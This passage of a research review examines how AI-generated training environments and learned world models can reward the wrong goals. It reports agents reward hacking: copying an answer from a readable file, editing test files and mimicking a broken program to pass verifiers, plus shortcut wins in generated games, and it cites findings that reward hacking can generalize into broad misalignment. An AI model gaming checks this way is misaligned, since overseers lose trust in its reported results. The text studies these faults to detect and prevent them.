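For games, the validation program loads the code, starts a game and tries a few actions. About 85% of the games ran as first written, and automatic repairs fixed many of the rest. The designer's instructions also forbid common shortcuts. For example, no single action may win the game, and the opening text must not give away the solution. A language model that reviewed the finished games judged 97–98% of them well posed.

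Liu and colleagues print two of the games in full, and both have shortcuts. In the first, from step 0, the player co-owns a car with an elderly grandfather and must make sure they can keep it after he dies. The reference solution has eight steps, including getting legal advice and checking the lender's claim to the car. In the code, however, the grandfather agrees to transfer the title regardless of what is in his will, and the player wins as soon as they ask him, which they can do from the opening list of actions.

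In the second game, from step 384, the player is supposed to take a gas through a cycle of heating, expansion and cooling and determine the overall change in entropy. The player never has to state that change. After each action, the game prints a list of possible next actions, and the correct one is always at the top. A player who picks the first item four times wins without knowing any physics. The same rule wins the car game for about three-quarters of its random starting conditions.

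"Choose the first action on the list" is therefore a proxy goal that works in a game about thermodynamics and usually works in one about family law. The Vendi score would not detect this, because it compares the text of the games rather than the strategies that win them. *R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) describes a related failure in earlier self-play systems, where questions that look diverse collapse into recurring patterns.

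Two games are too few to tell how common the shortcut is, or whether the agent learned it. Researchers could test both, because the public SPADE release includes the generated environments and the trained models. They could measure how often the shortcut works by running a scripted player that always picks the first action. They could then shuffle the action lists and compare the trained model with the original model. A larger drop in the trained model's return would suggest that it had learned to rely on the order. Shuffling leaves the best achievable return unchanged, so it would create distinguishing levels, as reflecting a Kinetix level does.

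Tool-use environments go through two more checks. A program rejects an environment if one of its success tests crashes from the start under every random seed it tries, and a language model looks for tasks that are impossible or already complete. A customer-support environment from step 392 passed both checks. Its first instruction is to find all new, high-priority tickets, but the success test only counts these tickets, so it passes before the agent does anything. The environment marks the instruction as complete even though the search in the reference solution returns an empty list. In a banking environment, the agent has to pay an invoice from a checking account, but the test accepts payment from any account.

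The hint doesn't protect against such faults, because the model that writes the hint reads the code and may describe what the code rewards rather than what the instruction means. Where the two differ, high regret can lead the agent towards the wrong goal.

### A proxy that the instructions anticipate

In SPADE's tool-use design, about one environment in seven includes a request that none of its ordinary tools can satisfy, and the agent completes that step only by declining. This targets a proxy that people had already noticed, because these environments distinguish calling a tool from doing what the user needs. The tasks in Agent World Model could not make this distinction because they were always solvable.

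On BFCL tests with a missing function, the three SPADE models improved by 6 to 10.5 points, whereas imitation training in EnvScaler had left its model's score almost unchanged. Scores on the ordinary multi-turn tests rose by similar amounts, so the gain may reflect greater general ability. The agent declines by calling a special tool, and the instructions call for that tool only in environments with an impossible request. The tool's presence is therefore a new clue, and an agent could learn to decline something whenever the tool is available. The designer could remove the clue by including the tool in every environment.

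### SPADE as a search for proxy goals

The hint gives SPADE something that the search methods in JaxNav and Kinetix lacked, a better player for a level that the agent always fails. For the four example mazes used earlier to compare regret estimates, a good hint would produce these rewards:

| Maze | Regret from hint | SPADE's blended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 0.99 | 0.40 |
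| Cheese on the way, along one of two routes | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 |

The designer would still get more reward for the maze that the mouse solves half the time by accident, but it would get at least some for the maze where the proxy does the most harm. The memory could also help, since it favours games with high regret whatever their win rate. A maze with the cheese elsewhere could be the starting point for variants, including some that the mouse occasionally solves.

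Even after SPADE finds such a maze, the agent may not learn from it. SPADE uses the hinted attempts only to measure regret, so if all 64 attempts without the hint fail, the agent gets no useful training signal from that game. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, the agent would have about a 47% chance of succeeding at least once before the designer replaced the game. Researchers could instead train the agent to imitate its successful hinted attempts with the hint removed. This would be a direct way to try to make the third assumption of the equilibrium proof hold, which is that the agent can learn to do without the hint.

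Sharing weights between the hinted and unhinted attempts also causes a problem. If a mouse's habit of running to the corner is so strong that it ignores the hint, both average returns are 0 and the maze looks impossible. The estimate would then fail on the proxies that the model follows most consistently, much as PAIRED fails when both of its agents have learned the same proxy. A copy of the model saved before training, or a different model, could play the hinted attempts instead. It might be less skilled, but it would not have picked up the habit during the same training.

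The designer could also share the agent's blind spots. A model that assumes the cheese is in the corner may never write a maze with the cheese elsewhere. When the designer writes hints, reading the code may protect it somewhat, because the code contains the winning condition. It has no comparable help in noticing its assumptions when it writes new games. The documents supply new subjects, but games on different subjects can have the same shortcut, as the two printed games show.

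SPADE also searches far fewer levels than a maze generator. The main run produced 3,310 games, so about one in 200 would have to be distinguishing to match the roughly 16 distinguishing levels in the sparsest cheese maze runs. A designer that learns to target distinguishing levels could reach that rate, but Liu and colleagues did not measure how often SPADE produces them. Their benchmarks test whether a model can solve problems, not which goal it pursues when two conflict, though the missing-function tests are a partial exception.

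High regret would not settle that question either, because the agent might lack a skill rather than have the wrong goal. Two hints could help separate these explanations. The first would restate only the goal, for example that the mouse wins by touching the cheese, and the second would also explain how to get there. If the first hint is enough, the mouse already had the skill and was pursuing something else. If only the second helps, the mouse probably did not know the way.

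Changing the designer's reward involves a trade-off. For part of the 4-billion-parameter run, Liu and colleagues moved the band down to win rates between 0.2 and 0.4. With the other settings unchanged, the designer would then earn 0.52 instead of 0.40 for a game that the agent always fails without the hint but wins with it. However, it would also earn 0.12 instead of nothing for an impossible game. Dropping the band would give the highest reward to the game that is winnable only with the hint, without rewarding impossible ones. The designer's reward would then depend entirely on the hint's effect, and in the two smaller models the hint often made the agent worse.

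## Imagined Autocurricula and Genie: training inside learned world models

The rules of a world model's environment exist only in a neural network's weights, so someone who suspects a flaw can't read the code to find out which strategies win, as they could with one of SPADE's games. Because researchers can train a world model on recordings, it is useful for settings that are hard to program, such as a busy street. But the physics and the reward are then both predictions, which tend to be least reliable in situations that the recordings rarely contain. Distinguishing levels are often such situations.

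### How a network replaces a simulator

An ordinary simulator stores the position of every object and applies programmed rules to update it. A world model that works with images does neither. Each step goes as follows:

1. The agent receives the latest image and chooses an action.
2. One network takes the last few images and actions and predicts the next image.
3. Another network predicts the reward and whether the episode has ended.
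4. The predicted image becomes the agent's next observation and part of the input for the next prediction.

Google's *Ask a Techspert* traces the idea's popularity to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who trained a world model on images.

Because each prediction feeds into the next, errors can build up. Suppose every predicted image had a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, such as a missing wall. An episode of 22 images would have about an 80% chance of having no such mistakes. A minute of video at 24 images per second has 1,440 images, so the error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 6,500 for the same 80% chance.

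### Prioritized replay inside a world model

In *Imagined Autocurricula*, the agent learns offline, meaning it has a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything in the real environment. The recordings cover seven Procgen games, including CoinRun, with 1 million transitions from 200 levels of each game. Each transition consists of an image, an action, a reward and the next image. Fully trained agents produced a third of the recordings, agents about half as good produced another third, and the rest came from random play.

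The world model is a diffusion model. It learns to recover a recorded image from a copy with random noise added, using the previous four images and actions. To predict a new image, it starts from noise and removes it in five steps. The researchers chose this design partly because it preserves small details such as rewards and enemies. A separate network with ten output heads predicts reward and the end of the episode, and the agent receives the average of the ten predictions. Both networks stay frozen while the agent trains.

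Each imagined episode starts from a recorded image and lasts between 5 and 22 steps. Half the time, the system picks the starting image and length at random. Otherwise, prioritized level replay (PLR) supplies both from its buffer. PLR scores episodes using a variant of positive value loss, which is high when an episode goes better than the agent's value network predicted.

Training is slow. The world model took about 10 hours to train on one GPU, and each agent then took about four days to complete 5 million steps, or about 14 steps per second. Regret-based training in the cheese maze runs at about 40,000 steps per second.

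The researchers tested the agents in the real games, on levels outside the 200 they had recorded. The table compares the full method against training on random imagined episodes and, for each game, against the best method that learned directly from the recordings.

| Game | Best offline method without a world model | Random imagined episodes | Imagined Autocurricula |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
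| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

The coin in CoinRun is worth 10 points, so a return of 6.20 means the agent collected it in about 62% of levels. Random imagined episodes did roughly as well as the best offline method, and nearly all the improvement came from choosing which episodes to replay. Each figure is an average over only three training runs, but the differences are large compared with the variation between runs. In CoinRun, the standard deviations were 0.14 for the full method, 0.15 for random episodes and 0.31 for the best offline method.

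In CoinRun, PLR at first selected episodes about as long as random ones, but after roughly 4 million training steps it began to favour much longer ones.

### A level is a recorded moment and a length

A level in the cheese maze specifies where everything is, whereas a level in *Imagined Autocurricula* is only a recorded starting point and a step count. The paper's pseudocode instead stores the whole imagined episode, which also begins with a recorded image.

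Each game has about 1 million possible starts and 18 possible lengths, which gives roughly 18 million levels, all starting in the same 200 layouts. PLR can favour starts in front of a wide gap or close to the end, but it cannot specify a new position for the coin, because neither the start nor the length controls where the coin is.

Two episodes from the same start can lead through different scenery. The screen in CoinRun shows only part of a level, so the world model has to generate whatever comes into view as the character runs. It produces each image from fresh random noise, which the buffer does not store. An unusual layout could appear by chance, but without a seed, PLR could not reliably recreate it.

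### Coin or end of the level?

*Imagined Autocurricula* does not indicate where the coin was in the recordings or mention any change to CoinRun. In the standard game the coin is always at the far right, so it was probably there in all 200 levels. The rest of this argument is an inference from that assumption, not an experimental result.

In the recordings, the reward arrives when the character touches the coin at the end of the level. A reward network that responds to reaching the end would therefore fit the data almost as well as one that responds to touching the coin. Only recordings in which the character reaches the end without touching the coin, for example by jumping over it, could distinguish the two, and these may be rare.

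Suppose the coin is on a ledge halfway through the level, and an agent runs past it to the end. If the network responds to the end of the level, the agent still gets the full reward, and training reinforces the proxy goal of running right. A maze that rewarded reaching the corner would have the same problem, but there a person could find the mistake by reading the reward function.

The short episodes make this network especially important. Reward comes only at the end of a game, and an imagined episode lasts at most 22 steps, so only episodes that start fairly close to the end can reach a reward. In other episodes, the agent relies on its value network, which learns from the same predicted rewards.

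If the ten output heads made different predictions about a displaced coin, the system could flag the episode or leave it out. But all ten are trained on the same recordings, so they could also make the same wrong prediction. The researchers use only the heads' average during training and list better uncertainty estimates as future work.

Prioritized replay could make errors in the predicted reward more harmful. If the network wrongly predicts a reward for reaching, for example, a yellow patch in the background, the agent's return will be higher than the value network predicted the first time it reaches the patch. PLR will then replay that starting point more often. The starting point's score will fall once the value network learns to predict the reward, but by then the agent may have learned to look for yellow patches.

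The returns in the real games show that the predictions were good enough to teach useful behaviour on ordinary levels. They cannot show whether the network had learned to reward the coin or the end of the level, because the coin is also at the end in ordinary test levels.

An experimenter could test the reward network directly, without training an agent. They could put the coin halfway through a level of the real game and record a scripted player twice, once touching the coin and once jumping over it and running to the end. Feeding both recordings to the network would show which event it rewards.

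### From Genie to Genie 4

DeepMind's Genie models can create a world from a picture or a description, so their worlds don't have to start from a moment in a recording. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained the first version, *Genie*, on 30,000 hours of internet videos of two-dimensional platform games.

Such videos do not record which buttons the player pressed, so one network infers the actions by comparing the images before and after each step and compressing the change into one of eight codes. Another must reconstruct the later image from the earlier ones and the code, so the code comes to represent the most important change, such as a move to the left. A person or an agent then controls the game by choosing codes. Players have to discover what each code does, but its meaning stays the same from one world to the next.

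The original Genie had a memory of 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds at the frame rate of its training video, and it produced only about one frame per second. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2, which turns a single image into a three-dimensional world that a person or an agent can explore with a keyboard and mouse.

Genie 3 generates a world from a text description and runs it in real time at 24 frames per second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report that its worlds stay largely consistent for a few minutes and that its visual memory reaches back up to one minute. Further text can change a world while it is running, for example by altering the weather or adding an object or character. Parker-Holder and Fruchter suggest using these changes to prepare agents for unexpected situations. The agent's actions are more limited, and in their tests it only navigated.

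*Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) describes a prototype based on Genie 3 that opened to some subscribers in the United States in January 2026. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie Prototype To Create Model Worlds* reports that the prototype limited each world to 60 seconds and did not yet include text events.

Genie 4 followed in late October 2026, initially for selected testers, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*. It adds sound and uses DeepMind's Gemini models to interpret prompts, plan events and help keep the world coherent. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, it supports only a few minutes of continuous interaction, and objects and visual details can still change or disappear. This drift becomes more noticeable in longer runs, after several complex text edits, and when the viewer moves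 around. The page presents training agents such as SIMA as a possible application rather than something Genie 4 has already done.

### SIMA 2 in Genie's worlds

SIMA 2 is a DeepMind agent built on a small Gemini model. It takes in images and written instructions and acts in virtual worlds using a keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) used Genie 3 to test the agent and to train it further.

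The team tested SIMA 2 by giving it instructions in lifelike city and nature scenes that Genie 3 had generated. The agent had trained only in video games and research environments, but it could find its way to particular places and objects. The team describes the test as qualitative and gives no success rate.

The training experiment divided a set of Genie worlds into urban scenes for training and natural scenes for testing. Most tasks involved navigation, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store or walking to a red mushroom. Training followed a loop:

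1. SIMA 2 attempts a task.
2. A Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success.
3. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts and tries again.

Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural tasks. This is good evidence that an agent can learn transferable skills inside a prompted world model, at least for navigation.

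The same kind of Gemini judge scored both training and testing, so it is less clear how much of the gain came from better behaviour and how much from learning what the judge rewards. A more independent check used ASKA, a commercial survival game that SIMA 2 had not seen in its earlier training. People instructed the trained agent step by step, and it got much further through the game than the original agent, eventually building a shelter. The Genie experiment included no comparable check.

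The source of the Genie tasks is also uncertain. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a general cycle in which Gemini provides the initial task and the reward. The paper describes the same arrangement, but some of its experiments use fixed sets of tasks, and it does not specify who wrote the Genie tasks.

When Gemini sets the tasks, it is instructed to propose ones that the agent can probably achieve from where it is. It can also focus on skills that received low scores. These methods select tasks within a world, but the SIMA Team did not use regret or any similar score to choose the worlds themselves. The team also did not test for goal misgeneralization.

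### Could a prompt create a distinguishing level?

Suppose the lollipops were on the counter in every candy store where an agent trained. "Find a lollipop" and "walk to the counter" would then require the same behaviour. A level with the lollipops beside the entrance and nothing on the counter would distinguish the two goals. Nobody can select such a level from recordings that lack it, but a person could describe it to Genie in one sentence. A language model could write many such descriptions, which would combine the flexibility of OMNI-EPIC with scenes that are hard to program.

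The generated store might not match the description. Some example prompts on DeepMind's Genie 4 page state a requirement and then repeat it as a prohibition. One specifies exactly two axolotls and then adds "no more", while another specifies a train on the nearest track and then rules out a distant one. This repetition suggests that the prompt writers expected Genie to depart from their instructions. A person or a vision model would therefore have to check each world before the agent enters it.

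The world could also change during the attempt. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of someone who turns a corner in a generated castle and comes back to find an extra tower. If the lollipops disappeared the same way, the level would become impossible.

It would be more misleading if lollipops appeared on the counter. A world model learns to predict what usually happens, so if most candy stores in its training videos have sweets on the counter, it may tend to add them there by mistake. A distinguishing level would then become an ordinary one, and the agent would succeed by following its proxy. DeepMind does not report whether drift tends to go in this direction, but an experimenter could measure it by generating unusual scenes and counting how often they become more typical.

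Discarding every run in which the lollipops move would help, but it would remove some of the most useful runs. An agent that heads for the counter turns its back on the entrance, so the lollipops are out of view for longer and are more likely to change. If there were a 5% chance of a change each time they left the view, they would be unchanged in only about 60% of levels after leaving it ten times.

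Adding the lollipops with a text event after the agent has entered would make it easier to compare two versions of the same store. However, drift gets worse after several complex edits, so it would be safer to describe the important objects at the start and minimize later changes.

Real-time generation also limits the size of the search. At one minute per attempt, a single copy of Genie 3 would need about three years to match the 1.6 million mazes of one cheese maze run. Many copies could run at once, but the prompts would still have to be targeted at likely proxies, as with environments written in code.

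### Checking the physics

One successful attempt proves that a level is solvable in Kinetix, but in Genie it proves only that the network can generate a video of success. The agent might have walked through a glass door or reached a shelf that would be too high in a real store. No real agent could match such an attempt, so regret calculated from it would be too large.

Text can make this problem worse. In a robotics experiment on the Genie 4 page, a Gemini model writes a detailed plan, and Genie receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. If a caption describes a robot lifting a cup, Genie might show the cup rising even when the robot's grip would have slipped. In a search for distinguishing levels, the text should therefore describe the scene and let the world model determine the result of the agent's actions.

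The most direct check is to build some of the same levels in a programmed simulator, run several agents in both versions, and compare their success rates separately for ordinary and distinguishing levels. If the rates agree on both kinds, there is some reason to trust Genie in similar scenes that nobody has programmed. Agreement on ordinary levels alone would not be enough, because if Genie wrongly restores the usual arrangement, the error affects only the distinguishing levels.

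Another approach is to look for situations where a world model is uncertain and collect more recordings there. In *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments*, Savov, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) did this with their own open version of the original Genie. They first trained it on recordings of random play in hundreds of old platform games, then trained an agent to seek out scenes that were hard for the model to predict.

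The world model builds each image from a vocabulary of small pieces and assigns a probability to every possible piece. Its uncertainty is high when the probability is spread over many pieces. The agent's reward is the average uncertainty over only the most uncertain quarter of the image, because the background is usually easy to predict. Training the model further on the agent's recordings made its predicted images more accurate and more responsive to actions.

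This can fill gaps in the recordings, but only with situations that the original game can produce. An agent exploring standard CoinRun, for example, would never find a coin halfway through a level. The method also measures uncertainty about images rather than rewards, and a network's predictions can be wrong even when its measured uncertainty is low.

Average image accuracy is a poor guide to whether a small but important object is present. On fifty games, before the extra exploration, the model of Savov and colleagues had a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image accuracy, of 26.36. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that corresponds to an average squared error of about 0.0023. If a coin covers 5 by 5 pixels of a 64-by-64 image and differs from the background by 0.5, leaving it out adds only 25 × 0.25 / 4,096, or about 0.0015, to that error. This is less than the model's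 average error, yet the missing coin could change which behaviour is correct.

### Checking the reward

Genie 3 receives no information about the agent's goal, so the reward has to come from somewhere else. The Gemini judge used with SIMA 2 is given the instruction and has general knowledge about lollipops and counters, whereas the reward network in *Imagined Autocurricula* has to infer the goal from where past rewards occurred. The judge should therefore be less likely to confuse the coin with the end of a level.

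The judge can still make mistakes. The SIMA Team adjusted its instructions until its scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of recorded attempts. If few of those attempts showed a capable agent going confidently to the wrong place, good overall agreement would reveal little about how well the scores distinguish levels. The score also rewards agents for avoiding unnecessary actions. An agent that walks straight to an empty counter could therefore earn part of the score, while one that looks around the store before finding the lollipops could lose points.

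Random errors by the judge would do limited harm. Suppose it passes a share *a* of successful attempts and a share *b* of failed ones. If the agent's true success rate is *p*, the measured rate is

*b* + (*a* − *b*) · *p*.

An experimenter could compare an ordinary store with an otherwise similar distinguishing one. The measured difference in success would be the true difference multiplied by *a* − *b*. Suppose *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, and an agent succeeds in 90% of ordinary stores and never in distinguishing ones. It would appear to succeed in 83% of ordinary stores and 20% of distinguishing ones. That difference is 63 percentage points instead of 90, which is still easy to detect.

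The comparison fails if the judge makes a different kind of mistake on distinguishing levels. If it passed 80% of the attempts in which the agent walked to the empty counter, the measured rates would be 83% and 80%, and the proxy would be almost undetectable. To rule this out, people would need to watch a sample of attempts from the distinguishing levels. They would need to do this carefully, because human raters can disagree, which is why the SIMA Team collected five ratings per video in its human evaluations.

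## What agents learn when generated environments reward the wrong thing

A judge that passes an agent for walking to an empty counter makes a test unreliable. If a designer also uses the judge's scores to choose training levels, the agent can learn to exploit the mistake. A search for levels where the agent could have scored higher will also find levels where it could have done so by exploiting a scoring fault. This is the main reason to expect richer generators to be harder to control, since nobody can check the reward on every unusual level they produce.

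### How a scoring bug looks like high regret

Suppose a bug in the cheese maze's program gives the mouse a reward of 1 for stepping on the bottom-right square, as well as for reaching the cheese. This mouse has never visited that square. Measured regret is calculated from the program's rewards, while true regret counts only the cheese. The table ignores the small effect of delay.

| Maze | True regret | Measured regret |
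|---|---|---|
| The mouse always reaches the cheese | 0 | 0 |
| The mouse reaches the cheese half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Walls seal off the cheese, but the bottom-right square is open | 0 | 1 |

A designer that maximises measured regret picks the impossible maze, even though regret was supposed to rule out such mazes. Training there teaches the mouse to run to the bottom-right square. Once the mouse does so everywhere, measured regret is 0 in every maze where that square is open, so the designer's objective no longer favours them. True regret, however, is now 1 in every maze where the mouse could have reached the cheese but ran past it.

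For a policy π on one level, write *V* for the true return and *S* for the score that the program gives. Then

measured regret − true regret = (max *S* − max *V*) − (*S*(π) − *V*(π)).

The first bracket is what the fault adds to the best available result, and the second is what it adds to the agent's own result. The designer therefore tends to choose environments with the fault before the agent has learned to exploit it, and afterwards the fault can hide the agent's failures.

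Selection can also make rare faults common. If 100 of 100,000 generated levels have a bug like this one, and the designer keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest measured regret, all 100 could end up in the buffer, raising their share from 0.1% to 10%. The same concentration makes selecting by regret useful against rare proxy failures.

A practical estimate such as max-latest doesn't reflect the bug until an attempt triggers it. Random scoring errors, by contrast, can create estimated regret that training cannot lower. If a program passes 10% of attempts whatever the agent does, the best observed return is 1 and the average is 0.1, so the estimated regret stays at 0.9. The designer could keep choosing such levels indefinitely, much as it did when Beukman and colleagues included levels with unavoidable regret in their experiments.

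### How often generated environments have faulty scoring

Recent audits of environments for language-model agents suggest that faults are far more common than one in a thousand. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of synthetic environments in which an agent types commands into a computer. Each environment has instructions, files and a program, called a verifier, that scores the result. GPT-5.4 read all three parts without running them and looked for eight kinds of outcome, including leaked answers and verifiers that pass unfinished work.

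| Collection | No fault found | Verifier too weak |
|---|---|---|
| TMax | 35.8% | 40.4% |
| TermiGen | 10.1% | 51.4% |
| TerminalTraj | 3.3% | 67.2% |

Claude Opus 4.8 also judged 120 of the TMax environments, without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. It agreed on 94 of the 105 that GPT-5.4 had called faulty, but on only 6 of the 15 that GPT-5.4 had called clean. The share of sound environments may therefore be even lower than the table shows.

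Some agents exploited the faults openly. In one task, an agent had to read a scrolling news ticker from a video. Its transcript had a similarity of 0.37 to the correct text, below the required 0.85. It then copied the answer from a file that the environment had left readable, and received full reward. In another task, the agent had to imitate a program that compares software version numbers. The original program was broken and reported success for every input, so the agent wrote one that did the same and passed.

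Other verifiers rejected correct work. In one task, an agent had to find the strongest frequency in a DNA sequence. It found the true maximum, which was about four times as strong as the one the verifier accepted, and scored 0. The level also appears to have high regret, because an agent that gave that wrong answer would have scored 1. Training on such a level would penalise agents for following the instructions.

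Audits that require a working exploit give lower figures. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites one such audit, in which attacking agents found exploits in 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks, or about 16%. Environments can also have faults outside their scoring. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), agents could complete only 48.6% of the tasks in unchecked web environments written by a language model.

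### What training on faulty scores does

Several experiments confirm that optimisation exploits these faults. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) put realistic bugs into verifiers for mathematics, tool calls and code. Both search and a simple form of reinforcement learning exploited the bugs, producing behaviour with high reward but low correctness.

*LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that coding agents in a training pipeline looked up the solution in a project's history at rates of 4.6–20.5% and edited the test files at rates of 2.4–19.4% before the developers added defences. The developers then hid the history while the agent worked, withheld the tests until grading and blocked downloads of the published fix. In another 2.5% of cases, the grader itself applied the correct solution, so the reward did not depend on what the agent had done.

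Cleaner environments seem to produce better agents. Yao and colleagues cut TMax to about 3,500 environments, less than 30% of the original set, by removing those with apparent faults and those that GPT-5.4 failed twice. They also penalised agents for repeating nearly identical commands. Reinforcement learning then produced gains that were on average 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another. Those figures combine the effects of better scoring, easier tasks and the penalty.

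A more controlled experiment found almost no harm from weaker tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 programming tasks, with five runs each. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 100 tests per task. On new tasks, the version trained with the weaker tests scored 0.20 percentage points lower, and the statistical upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points.

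The weak tests rewarded many wrong programs. Of the 2,821 programs that passed them but failed the stricter set, about 48% were wrong, and the rest reflected quirks of the tests. The rate of false passes was at its long-run level from the first training steps, and the untrained model already made the same errors. Zhang concludes that training probably favoured mistakes the model already made and did not teach it to look for weak tests.

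This result is reassuring about small models that train briefly on a fixed set of tasks, but it doesn't cover designers that choose tasks by measured regret or agents that discover new exploits during training. Under the formula above, a fault the agent already benefits from lowers measured regret, while an undiscovered fault raises it and makes the designer more likely to choose that task. An experimenter could test this by adding prioritized replay to both versions and measuring whether the share of false passes grows.

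Consistent scoring errors can do more harm than random ones. Zhang cites work showing that training tolerates random errors in up to 15% of scores because they average out over many attempts. Errors from a weak test don't average out, because the test accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues deliberately added consistent errors. The results ranged from disappointing performance to collapse, depending on the pattern of errors.

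Learning to score well by exploiting flaws in a reward, known as reward hacking, may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), which Zhang cites as evidence that learning to hack rewards can make a model broadly misaligned. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also concludes from recent experiments that reward hacking generalizes widely.

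Zhang's own experiment does not contradict this. According to Zhang, the broader effect depends on the behaviour being understood as cheating, and the wrong programs in the experiment looked like honest attempts. Copying a leaked answer after a failed attempt is much closer to cheating. If that distinction holds, fixing leaked answers and editable tests is more urgent than fixing tests that miss honest mistakes.

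### Predicting an agent's goals from its training history

If faulty levels teach an agent the wrong goal early on, correcting the reward later may not remove it. The outcome depends on how an agent's goals build up over training. Brown and Young studied this in their small mazes, using correct rewards and no designer. They trained 12 agents to reach one kind of coloured shape and 96 to reach two kinds in turn. Another 190 agents trained with a second, irrelevant object in the maze. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts per pair.

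Brown and Young developed latent policy gradients, a method for predicting the agents' choices. It gives every colour and shape a number, and an object's value depends on the numbers for its features. Simulated training raises the value of the current goal object until that value reaches a target.

In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of its two features' values. Each feature's value starts at 0, the agent learns all features equally fast, and the target for the sum is 1. Training on red crosses raises "red" and "cross" to 0.5 each. When training switches to red rings, their colour already gives them a value of 0.5, so "red" and "ring" need to rise by only 0.25 each. The agent ends up with 0.75 for red, 0.5 for cross and 0.25 for ring. Offered a black cross and a black ring, it tends to choose the cross, even though it trained on rings most recently.

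In the real agents, too, a feature shared by both goals became stronger, and the new feature gained less value than it would have without the overlap. In the full method, features are also learned at different speeds and influence one another. Brown and Young fitted 57 settings to all 298 agents, and the resulting predicted values had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the values inferred from the agents' choices.

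When fitted only to agents with a single training goal, the method also predicted the choices of agents with two training goals better than the alternatives tested, including one that used only the latest goal. Ignoring the order of the two goals made the predictions only slightly worse. In this setting, the training history predicted the agents' goals fairly well, and most of the useful information was in which goals the agent had trained on.

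If a scoring bug had made red crosses the goal, switching to correctly scored red rings would not have removed the agent's attraction to crosses. In the simplified version, more training on rings alone never lowers the value of a cross. Adding a cross to the maze as a decoy does lower it, because the agent then has to prefer the ring. This suggests that correcting the reward may not be enough, and that the agent also needs levels where the old goal and the correct one conflict.

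Automatic environment generation differs greatly from the setting Brown and Young studied. They used one kind of network, one run per training history and at most two stages, while a designer may change the mix of levels thousands of times. Their method also takes the training goals as given, so anyone using it would have to know what the faulty levels had actually rewarded.

### The dispute over open-ended systems

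Researchers disagree about whether anyone can control a system that keeps generating new problems. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what an experimenter wants, what the algorithm rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary training, the reward is usually an attempt to describe what the experimenter wants. In open-ended search, it is often a guess about which pressures will lead to something useful. Agents can also end up pursuing something other than what was rewarded. Evolution, for example, selects for survival and reproduction, but it produced people who use birth control.

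Because of this indirectness, they expect open-ended search to be harder to control, but a heavily restricted search may no longer find anything new. They give one example of successful control and one of failure. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, while the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem that prompted their release.

The argument applies more strongly to POET's score limits and OMNI-EPIC's judgements of what is interesting, which are indirect in this sense, than to regret-based designers. A regret-based designer uses an explicit task reward, which an experimenter can at least inspect. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest stopping a search partway, continuing it in several copies with different random seeds and measuring how far they diverge. An exploit that most copies learned would probably be caused by the environments,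 while one that only a single copy learned would more likely be due to chance.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), who include developers of PAIRED and ACCEL, make the opposing case in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They call a system open-ended for an observer if it keeps producing things the observer could not have predicted, and if seeing more of its output helps the observer predict what comes next. A television showing random noise is not open-ended, because nothing it shows is new once the observer has learned how the noise is distributed.

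They argue that a superhuman system has to make discoveries that people have not made, and that a fixed dataset eventually offers nothing new. The system must therefore generate new experience and learn to choose what to learn from. They use XLand's adaptive agent to show how a limited environment space restricts learning. The agent began to gain new abilities more slowly after about a month of training, partly because the tasks were not rich enough.

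Hughes and colleagues accept the risk that agents will misgeneralize goals or exploit badly specified objectives. They argue that safety and usefulness largely coincide, because a system is no longer open-ended for people who can't understand its output. They want researchers to work on safety and usefulness together.

That reply is weaker for faulty rewards, because an observer can get better at predicting a system's output without noticing that its scoring is wrong. Someone could read hundreds of SPADE's games, learn what kinds of subjects and puzzles to expect, and still miss that choosing the first action on the list often wins.

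*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025; originally titled *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*) argues for safeguards. Its best argument is that safeguards can stop working once the system produces things unlike anything earlier checks covered. A verifier that is correct on a designer's first 1,000 levels may fail on the next 1,000, especially if the designer is looking for levels unlike the earlier ones.

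They propose oversight that adapts with the system, limits on how much its output can change from one step to the next, and adversarial tests of the whole process instead of a single finished model. They also argue that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third. The cheese maze is a counterexample to the strict version of that claim. Letting ACCEL move the cheese made its levels more novel and its agents safer with little loss of speed, because the program could still detect exactly when the mouse had reached the cheese. The trade-off is more plausible when checking a new level takes much longer than generating it.

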